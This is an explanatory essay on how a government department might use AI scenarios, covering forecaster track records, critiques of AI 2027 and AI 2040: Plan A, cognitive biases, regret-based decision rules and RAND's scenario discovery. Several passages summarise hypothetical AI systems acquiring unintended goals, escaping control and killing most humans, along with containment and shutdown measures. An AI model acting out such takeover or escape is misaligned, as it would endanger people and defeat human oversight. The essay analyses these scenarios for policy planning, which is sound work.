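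This record gives the department a reason to try a higher probability for take-off, perhaps 30% or 40%, and see what changes. It is a weaker reason to expect more disruption, because the forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities, not its effect on the economy.

Nobody can yet check the probabilities given to the scenarios. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that it has not arrived, so forecasts of its arrival can't yet be compared with a result. Someone who predicts next year's test scores accurately may be poor at predicting such a loosely defined event ten years away. There is also no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

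They support their scepticism with an older analysis of 95 predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. That finding is unreliable because, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, it came from a spreadsheet error, and both original researchers agreed. The lack of resolved forecasts is still enough reason for caution.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. If governments responded to a forecast of a 20% chance of take-off by agreeing to limit training, take-off might not happen, but that would not show that 20% had been too high.

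The department can at least find out whose judgement to trust over short periods. Every quarter, it could ask its advisers for the probability of events that will be settled within a year, such as an AI agent causing an outage at a government agency, and score each forecast by the square of the gap between forecast and result. If the event happens, an adviser who gave it 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better. Good scores would not prove that an adviser's figure for take-off is right, but if the advisers underestimate AI several quarters in a row, the department has grounds to raise that figure before 2030.

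## Judging a single detailed story: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The department's minister has not read any of the sets of scenarios her officials collected, but she has read *AI 2027* and asks them whether to believe it. Marcus notes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the American vice-president, JD Vance, says he has read it too. A long story can reach people who would never read a table of five scenarios, but it gives them no other scenario to compare it with.

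The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast, so readers need to know how likely its events are. The project's second story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan. To judge it, readers need to know how likely governments are to try the plan and whether it would work if they did.

In *AI 2027*, AI systems become good enough at programming by early 2027 to greatly speed up AI research. China steals the leading American company's model. The systems keep improving their successors, which by the end of the year far surpass the best humans at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the systems have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The story has an ending for each outcome of the vote. If the company races on, its AI systems spend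 two years building robots and factories, then kill almost everyone in 2030 with a biological weapon. If it slows down, it switches to a safer design, which turns out to work.

Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, explained in a podcast interview how they chose these events (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). On the largest questions, such as whether AI systems would end up with goals their makers did not intend, they wrote what they considered most likely. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, the systems in the story come to value things like power for their own sake, and Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The authors therefore chose the outline because they thought it probable and much of the detail because they thought it plausible, but they wrote both with the same confidence.

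### Why detail persuades

Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Critics can misuse this calculation by giving each step the chance it would have on its own, when the steps in a story often make one another more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the other nine has a 97% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has a 61% chance. An improbable story can also have a probable outcome, because other events could lead to it. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, the loss of human control no longer depends on any particular weapon. Readers may remember the killing of all humans best, but Lifland puts the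 chance of that below 50%, even after an AI takeover.

People often find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, an error that Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving people a reason for it.

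In the same paper, 142 students read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Other psychologists objected that some people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Wording does affect the answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The department can ask for counts in the same way, asking the minister in how many of 100 possible futures AI automates its own research by 2028, and in how many of those China has also stolen the leading model.

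Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then rated that candidate as more likely to win. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) found that the effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Compared with students who had imagined nothing, those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who had to imagine an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. A vivid account of take-off may therefore raise a reader's estimate of its probability, while a dense technical one may lower it, even if both describe the same events.

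Listing the ways something could happen tends to raise estimates as well. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked Stanford students what share of deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total was 73%. This was closer to the truth, since more than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes. But asking about unnatural causes separately in the same way raised that estimate from 32% to 53%, much further from the truth. Breaking a future into parts can remind people of things they had forgotten, but a higher estimate afterwards isn't necessarily more accurate.

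*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, warns in a footnote that writers may overestimate the likelihood of a future because they have described it in such detail. The laboratory studies used a sentence or a short passage, so nobody knows how strongly a story as long as *AI 2027* affects its readers. The minister's officials could ask for her estimate of take-off before she reads such a story, then give her an equally vivid account of a slowdown.

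### The likeliest year and the middle year

People arguing about *AI 2027* often confuse a forecast's mode with its median. The mode is the most likely date, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. This invented forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI shows how far apart the two can be.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
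| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative probability passes 50% in that year. Someone who holds this view can sensibly set a story in 2027 and still bet four to one that superhuman AI will not arrive that year.

AI 2027 is a similar case. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on it. They kept the original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been a nuisance. Other members of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a 20% chance of events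 moving at least that quickly. A story set in 2027 fits this description exactly in the invented forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their medians a good deal over the years. This table gives some of the dates by which they thought artificial general intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

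| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Around the start of 2026, the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. The AI Futures Project complained that they had compared the mode of his old forecast (the single most likely date) with a median from its new model, and had mistaken a calculation based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's own view. The complaint was justified, but the newspapers were right that his prediction had moved later. His median had slipped by about two and a half years in nine months.

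### A story in which little goes wrong

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admired *AI 2027* and expected humans to lose control of AI at about the time it describes. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms called the story "unrealistically smooth" because it repeatedly follows the most plausible next step. People who plan building projects this way usually finish late. Harms listed events that could intervene, such as heavy tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan or the arrest of an important chief executive. Some surprises would speed AI up, but Harms expected the worst delays to be larger than the largest speedups.

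Suppose a story has ten stages, and each has a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking nine. An author who always picks the most likely length for each stage will write a story that lasts 30 months. But the average total is 48 months, and the chance of finishing in 30 is less than 3%.

Lifland accepts much of this criticism. In the AXRP interview, he gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who writes down the most likely thing for every month will always leave it out. But the event has a 60% chance of happening at least once in the 30 months from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2027. If there are five independent events of this kind, the chance that none happens is only about 1%. Lifland thinks the story should probably have included more such events, but each one would have been unlikely, and critics would have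 attacked the story for including it.

To deal with this, planners could list ten disruptive events, give each a monthly probability, and use random numbers to decide which ones occur. If they did this for five versions of the story, no single accident would look like a prediction, and readers would see how much disruption is normal.

So far, the story has been too fast on some measures and too slow on at least one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the story's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Most of the story's qualitative predictions were on time. Kokotajlo also forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By April, he had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI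 Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A larger change followed on 10 November 2026, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* had placed that level of AI-driven acceleration five months later. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

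In the update, all six forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler calculations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

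This support is less independent than it seems, because several of the calculations use METR's estimate and others extrapolate from what AI company staff report about their own work. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that many of those who responded were sceptical, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress and thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

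If the minister had dismissed *AI 2027* in January because its lead author had "delayed" his prediction, she would have had to reconsider by November. Harms's warning about smoothness still applies to the new forecasts, most of which continue recent trends. But the biggest surprise of 2026 was an acceleration, so she should not assume that surprises will always mean more time.

### Writing a world in which the policy works

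The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy writes a detailed, plausible account of a world in which the policy makes things better. After each event, the writer asks what happens next, and whether any person, company or government in the story has missed an obvious chance to serve its own interests. If the writer cannot reach a good outcome unless someone misses such a chance, the policy has a problem.

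One example in the article is a law that makes AI companies strictly liable for the harm they cause, so that they must pay even if they were careful. The article places this law in the world of *AI 2027*, where the leading American company is using an AI system that makes its research 50 times faster but does not know whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, so the American company gives up its lead if it shuts the system down, but may lose control of the system if it keeps using it.

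The writer now has to explain how the law changes the company's decision. The AI Futures Project suggests that the law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but sees no role for it at this point. Courts award damages after harm has occurred, and if AI systems have taken over, there may be no court left to award them.

A supporter of the law could reply that it was meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI while the courts still worked. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply. The two sides can then discuss how likely that situation is, and how much the writer had to distort the main story before the law made a difference. They have learned that the law may reduce misuse but would do little in a race between companies that might lose control of their systems. The supporter could still argue that years of liability would have made the company more careful before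 the crisis began, which a story that starts mid-crisis would leave out.

Scenario scrutiny also changed one of the group's own plans. In its second story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman programmer. While writing, it realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group went back and added an emergency programme to develop that technology, and gave such work a higher priority in its real policy advice.

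The department can test its modest response capacity in the same way. In its invented story, AI agents begin emptying the bank accounts of small firms in March 2028. The response team identifies the agents within a day and decides to have the banks block them. The official writing the story then discovers that only the financial regulator can give that order, and that it normally gives two weeks' notice. The department had planned to spend its first year hiring, but it should probably begin by negotiating an emergency procedure with the regulator.

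Passing this test is only weak evidence that a policy is good, since a skilled writer can find a happy ending for many bad policies. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to requiring a blueprint from a construction company bidding for a contract. A client can reject a company that has no workable blueprint, but would not hire a company just because it has one. A policy should also work in other plausible futures.

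### Plan A

*AI 2040* is a much larger piece of scenario scrutiny. In its announcement of the story, the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. In the story, governments use the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes in detail. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find almost all the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the other 1.5%, it would need more than ten years to reach a take-off on its own. Inspectors therefore don't need to find every chip, but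 the deal must achieve its purpose within that time.

In the early 2030s both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use large numbers of these systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. The systems stay in guarded data centres that they should not be able to escape even if they tried. By 2040 experts trust the new AI enough to give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments still decide everyday policy. The economy grows so quickly that an annual payment to every American citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

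The authors don't expect governments to do all this. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of occurring. It also cites their estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. If the 48% applies once the deal is in force, the chance that governments adopt the plan and it lasts ten years intact is about 2–8%.

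A recommendation can be worth making even if few people will follow it, though a forecast with those odds would be poor. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo believes that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing. On that view, even a small increase in the chance of a better path is valuable. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly would see mainly the plan's drawbacks.

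Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, worries about what would happen if the deal broke down. Mowshowitz calls this the "dry tinder" problem in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. During a slowdown, factories may keep making chips that AI developers are not allowed to use fully. If the number of chips doubled every year for six years, a country that then abandoned the deal would have 64 times as many as at the start, and its AI could advance much faster than if there had been no deal.

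AI 2040 answers that each country could destroy the other's AI data centres if the other broke the agreement. Friedman objects that this could make things less stable. Countries can hide nuclear missiles in submarines and strike back after an attack, but they would lose exposed data centres at once, so a false alarm might tempt either side to strike first. Neither argument settles how large the danger is, which depends on how many spare chips would build up, how quickly inspectors would notice a breach, and how calmly the two governments would behave in a crisis.

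Other critics doubt that the two countries would sign at all. The authors argue that China is behind in AI and would welcome an agreement that prevented America from pulling further ahead. Friedman replies that the concessions that make the deal attractive to China, such as access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved America's lead, China would see it as a way to hold China back. This objection is more serious than the general complaint that the plan is unrealistic, because it identifies a bargain that the story has to make believable.

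The doubts about economics are easier to separate from the plan. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), the columnist James Pethokoukis finds the economics weak and wonders whether that should reduce his trust in the rest. A writer who is wrong about growth may still be right about inspecting data centres, so a reader should ask whether the plan needs the doubtful claim. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would survive much slower growth, though the deal might then offer less to the citizens and governments who have to support it.

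Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people using AI to solve alignment would probably reach the wrong answers. But he can imagine the attempt producing evidence that persuades leaders to shut down advanced AI development. Readers who judge only the story's ending would therefore miss that a plan can fail at its stated aim and still lead to something its critics prefer.

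### When the author controls the events

Friedman objects mainly to the method, arguing that a story written to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. In *AI 2040*, America makes wise choices because the authors decided it would. Astral Codex Ten calls this "narrative fiat", but explains that other countries still have to behave believably, including by trying to cheat.

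Because of this rule, the story cannot show that an American president would propose the deal, or that Congress, the courts and the companies would go along with it. It can still help readers judge whether China would have reasons to accept and whether inspectors could catch a country that cheated. Both questions are about what would follow if America acted, so engineers and diplomats can examine the answers without believing that America will act.

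The authors still decide what counts as believable behaviour by China, so they could make its leaders more cooperative than real ones would be. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, called it an optimistic forecast and found it hard to tell which parts the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. The authors point to a supplement that separates the two. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes Davidson's and Ngo's criticisms as constructive, but says that Krier misrepresented the plan.

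Writing a story can constrain its author more than it might seem. For *AI 2027*, Lifland and the other authors tried to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to make AI safe. They could not find a realistic one, because a longer delay required countries to act in ways they found implausible. They published a luckier ending, which Harms thought contained "wildly optimistic miracles". Their failed attempt is better evidence of how difficult a last-minute slowdown would be than the published ending is of its chances, although other writers might have found a route they missed.

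A story becomes a fairer test when its author doesn't control everyone in it. The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which each participant plays a company, a government or another party and pursues its aims. The department could ask a sceptical colleague to play the AI company in its story about emptied bank accounts. If the company's lawyers refuse to name the customer who runs the agents, the official writing the story must get round the refusal or admit that the policy fails. The players may all share assumptions about AI, so it helps to include someone who rejected the policy from the start.

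### How readers take the stories

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prophecy about a specific year. Lifland told AXRP that the name was partly responsible, and that he and his co-authors had not expected people to focus so much on the year. They had stated their uncertainty several times, including in the first footnote, and later added a paragraph about it to the foreword. Harms had predicted that some unlikely event would cause a delay, and that people would then look back on the story and call it too fast. He wished *AI 2027* had made the same prediction more prominently.

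The AI Futures Project admits that the story form causes part of the problem. A writer cannot easily say in the middle of a story that America nationalises its AI companies "with 38% probability". Readers also cannot see which details support the conclusion and which only fill in the scene, though notes and supplements help those who open them.

Ngo advised leaving the dates out of *AI 2040*, for fear that people would notice little else. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks critics would have mocked a plan with no dates, and that readers who stop at the headline would never have studied the details anyway. Each is right about some readers. A planner can leave the dates out of the title but keep them in the text, where they force the planner to check whether there is enough time for each step.

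Published stories can also change what people do. Lifland says that some people have begun working on AI safety because of *AI 2027*, and thinks it has given them a clearer idea of the danger than other introductions would have. It drew far more attention than its authors had expected. One of its aims was to prompt alternative scenarios, but few people wrote good ones, so a single story shaped how many readers picture the future, with few equally detailed alternatives. Its effect on government policy is harder to establish, since a vice-president can read a story without changing policy.

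For the department, misreading *AI 2040* could do more harm than misreading *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2040 if governments carry out a plan to which it gives at most a 15% chance. Without the plan, the date is 2030. If the minister takes the title as a forecast, she may conclude that superintelligence is 14 years away and that the department can wait.

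## Choosing scenarios by their effect on a decision

At the department's first planning meeting, the director asked whether keeping the take-off scenario in the set would change what the department does. By this test, a scenario is worth including if it could change which option the department picks or reveal a way for that option to fail.

To apply the criterion, a planner needs a list of options and a rough idea of how each would turn out in each world. The table gives invented losses for the department, including both the money it spends and the damage it fails to prevent.

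| Option | Slowdown | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Modest capacity | 5 | 8 | 90 |
| Crash programme | 60 | 45 | 40 |

Each option is best in a different world. The department can compare them without probabilities by their regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given world than the best option for that world. If take-off comes, waiting loses 200 and the crash programme loses 40, so the regret of waiting is 160.

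| Option | Slowdown | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 160 | 160 |
| Modest capacity | 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Crash programme | 60 | 37 | 0 | 60 |

A common rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is modest capacity. Climate economists use it when they cannot assign probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) also describes a rule based only on each option's worst outcome, which it says is often too conservative. Here that rule would pick the crash programme, because its worst loss is 60, compared with 90 for modest capacity.

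Removing one world at a time shows which of them matter to the choice. Without take-off, the largest regrets are 2 for waiting, 5 for modest capacity and 60 for the crash programme, so waiting wins. If the official who cannot believe in take-off had it dropped, she would therefore also change the department's choice. Without the slowdown, the crash programme wins with a largest regret of 37. Without continued progress, the largest regrets stay at 160, 50 and 60, so modest capacity still wins. The department thinks continued progress is the most likely of the three worlds, but it is the only one whose removal leaves the choice unchanged. It might still matter to another decision, such as how many people the modest capacity should employ.

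### How much probability the choice needs

A director using minimax regret would choose modest capacity even if take-off had a one-in-a-million chance, although at those odds the department would lose less on average by waiting. So the director still needs a rough idea of how likely take-off is.

Suppose take-off has a probability *p* and the other two worlds share the rest equally. If take-off does not come, waiting loses 5 on average, modest capacity 6.5 and the crash programme 52.5. The expected losses are then:

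- Wait: 5(1 − *p*) + 200*p* = 5 + 195*p*
- Modest capacity: 6.5(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 6.5 + 83.5*p*
- Crash programme: 52.5(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 52.5 − 12.5*p*

Waiting and modest capacity have the same expected loss when 111.5*p* = 1.5, so *p* is about 1.3%. Modest capacity and the crash programme have the same expected loss when 96*p* = 46, so *p* is about 48%. Between these two probabilities, modest capacity has the lowest expected loss.

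| Chance of take-off | Wait | Modest capacity | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 | 7.3 | 52.4 |
| 5% | 14.8 | 10.7 | 51.9 |
| 20% | 44.0 | 23.2 | 50.0 |
| 40% | 83.0 | 39.9 | 47.5 |
| 60% | 122.0 | 56.6 | 45.0 |

The equal split between slowdown and continued progress is also a guess. If every future without take-off were a slowdown, modest capacity would be the best choice for any chance of take-off between 4.3% and 52%. If they were all continued progress, the range would be zero to 42.5%. Modest capacity is therefore the best choice for any chance of take-off between 4.3% and 42.5%, regardless of how the remaining probability is split.

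Two officials who put the probability of take-off at 5% and 30% would choose the same option, so they don't need to agree on the number. The department could also keep its plan if it raised its own estimate from 20% to 40%, as the forecasters' record of underestimating AI might justify. But someone who shares the AI Futures Project's November forecasts might put the probability of take-off by 2030 well above 48%, and would then want the crash programme. A sceptic who puts it at 1% should prefer to wait, and the difference between 1% and 5% is hard to defend with evidence.

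The losses are as uncertain as the probabilities. If modest capacity lost just over 100 in a take-off, instead of 90, its largest regret would rise above 60 and a planner using minimax regret would choose the crash programme, but the upper break-even probability would fall only from 48% to about 43%. A planner who uses the regret rule should check how close the two largest regrets are before relying on the option it selects.

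### Running the analysis backwards

With three options and three worlds, a planner can do all this by hand. Robust decision making, the method that RAND developed for deep uncertainty, applies the same idea to hundreds or thousands of futures. It takes five steps:

1. **List the options, goals and uncertainties.** The department might list its three options and the factors that could affect them, such as how fast AI improves, how much warning officials get, how many payments AI agents handle and how many specialists it can hire.
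2. **Run every option through many futures.** A computer model combines different values of these factors and estimates how each option performs in each combination.
3. **Find the failures.** The planners say what counts as failing, for example leaving benefits unpaid for more than a week, and mark every future in which an option does so.
4. **Describe where the failures lie.** Statistical software looks for the few conditions that best separate failures from successes. This step is called scenario discovery, because those conditions become the scenarios.
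5. **Revise the options.** The planners change an option to deal with its failures, then test it again.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for another one to be better, whereas they would normally agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan. The department can use the break-even probabilities to answer the same kind of question. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), a more recent account of the method, still gives its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

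One of their examples is a water agency in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. Its 2005 plan was to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures up to 2030 and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

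Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures: rainfall at least 10% lower, a fall of at least 3% in the share of rain that reached the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. The plan did poorly only if all three happened together. A workshop that varied one factor at a time could easily have missed this combination.

The researchers then tried a version of the plan in which the agency compared supply with demand every five years and acted if the gap grew too large. With the same first steps, this version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25. Doing everything on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change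 supported the plan.

The 200 futures were meant to cover a range of assumptions, so the 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The improvement was also in a computer model, and the people who reported it had developed the method. But the agency learned which conditions to watch for, and it could begin before anyone had settled how much the climate would change.

The second example is the terrorism insurance programme under which insurers later priced a car bomb in Atlanta. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew it, and wanted to know if it saved taxpayers money. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that it did not, having assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of model runs and found that the two that mattered most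 were the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured. The programme saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

Congress renewed the programme, though this does not prove that the analysis persuaded it. The case shows how much a single "base case" can leave out. Both agencies had omitted a scenario that would have reversed their answer, even though it was plausible, since governments often help people after disasters.

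### Describing where a plan fails

In step 4, the software usually describes failures with a box, which is a set of limits on some of the factors. Planners judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of the futures inside it that are failures. They need both measures because a box around every possible future has 100% coverage but doesn't separate failures from successes, while a tiny box around one failure has 100% density but leaves out nearly all the others.

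A common algorithm starts with the whole space and repeatedly removes a thin slice, choosing each slice so that failures become more concentrated in what remains. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies such an algorithm to 882 model runs, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 45 ÷ 89, or about 51%. But the box restricts six factors, and a story with six conditions is hard to make memorable, so a planner might accept a lower density in return for a simpler box.

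Suppose the department tests its modest capacity in 1,000 invented futures, and that capacity fails in 200 of them. The planners compare two ways of describing the failures.

| Description | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress takes off | 250 | 110 | 55% | 44% |
| Less than three weeks' warning, and AI agents handle over 40% of payments | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |

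The second description is better on both measures, and some of its failures happen in worlds where AI progress merely continues. The department had been arguing about the wrong scenario and should instead write one about a sudden failure of payment systems that depend on AI. The official who doubts take-off may find that scenario believable. The second description still leaves 80 failures unexplained, so the planners would run the search again on the futures outside the box.

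The planners have to choose which factors to vary, and how far, before the software runs, so they still face the problem of setting plausible limits. If nobody listed the department's dependence on AI agents as a factor, no algorithm could find it. And if the planners let warning times vary only between two and six months, the dangerous futures would never appear.

### Changing the options

Once the department knows where modest capacity fails, it can try to fix that weakness. It might sign contracts in advance with specialists and agree emergency powers with the financial regulator, so that capacity could expand within weeks of a warning. Suppose this adds 3 to the loss from modest capacity in the two milder worlds but cuts the loss in a take-off to 55. The losses are then 8, 11 and 55, and the regrets are 8, 3 and 15. The largest regret falls from 50 to 15, a bigger improvement than the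 department could get by choosing among its original options. If the remaining probability is again split equally between the milder worlds, the expandable version has the lowest expected loss when the chance of take-off is between about 8% and 74%.

It works only if the warning comes in time. Otherwise, the department loses 93 instead of 90, because the extra 3 it paid brought no benefit.

Sarma and colleagues suggest warning signs that should make governments reconsider plans based on slow progress, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or mostly automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying policy automatically to these signs. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The department could agree in advance who must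 meet within two days of a warning, and let those people decide whether to expand.

### RAND's advice to planners

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments spend less time debating exact probabilities and more on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", particularly those for which they are badly prepared. They compare this to defence planning. Officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they think it unlikely or disagree about the odds, because the consequences would be so serious.

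This advice uses two criteria, and "plausible" still comes first. The official who cannot believe in take-off could follow it exactly and reject the scenario before anyone looked at the consequences. A planner can avoid this by working out the losses first and discussing plausibility afterwards, when everyone can see what depends on it.

RAND's researchers also observe that planning for a hard case often produces tools that help in easier ones. In the department's example, the emergency procedure with the regulator would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack, but the crash programme loses 60 if progress slows. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate investments that are worth making at any speed of progress, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, from policies that make sense only if AI advances quickly or only if it advances slowly. They rely on argument and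 analogy, and do not compare agencies that planned this way with agencies that did not.

### A set chosen for variety

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried out a related approach. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, instead of ranking AI risks by likelihood. Britain's experience with pandemics shows why this could help. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

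The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they picked three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether a few actors or many had the technology, and whether the AI acted alone or a human approved its actions. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers, and if several fitted, they took the most severe. Four classes with eight combinations each would give 32 scenarios, but the paper counts 28 in one place and 29 in another.

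The team then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For every scenario, raters judged whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also used three-point scales to score its effectiveness and the harm it might do to others.

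The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It found that governments would have to prepare nearly all of the 13 in advance. In loss-of-control scenarios, a government would need as many as 12 of them at once, so it might still fail even if it had most of them. Governments could improvise more in response to cyberattacks and biological attacks, because existing institutions already deal with similar emergencies.

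The researchers also compared several rules for setting priorities. Bringing the responsible institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Bringing institutions together could stop it in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use could stop it in 32%. A government could therefore improve coordination before agreeing on its attitude to risk, but would have to agree on that attitude before deciding how much to spend on ways to cut off AI.

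The pilot also shows how including a scenario can change a plan. Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in scenarios of global catastrophe. The other four were ways to cut off AI systems or the computers and infrastructure they use, and were needed only in scenarios that threatened human survival. A planner who excluded those scenarios as too extreme would have left these four off the list. None of the rated capabilities was indispensable in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list may be missing capabilities for that scenario, or that an emergency response is the wrong way to address it.

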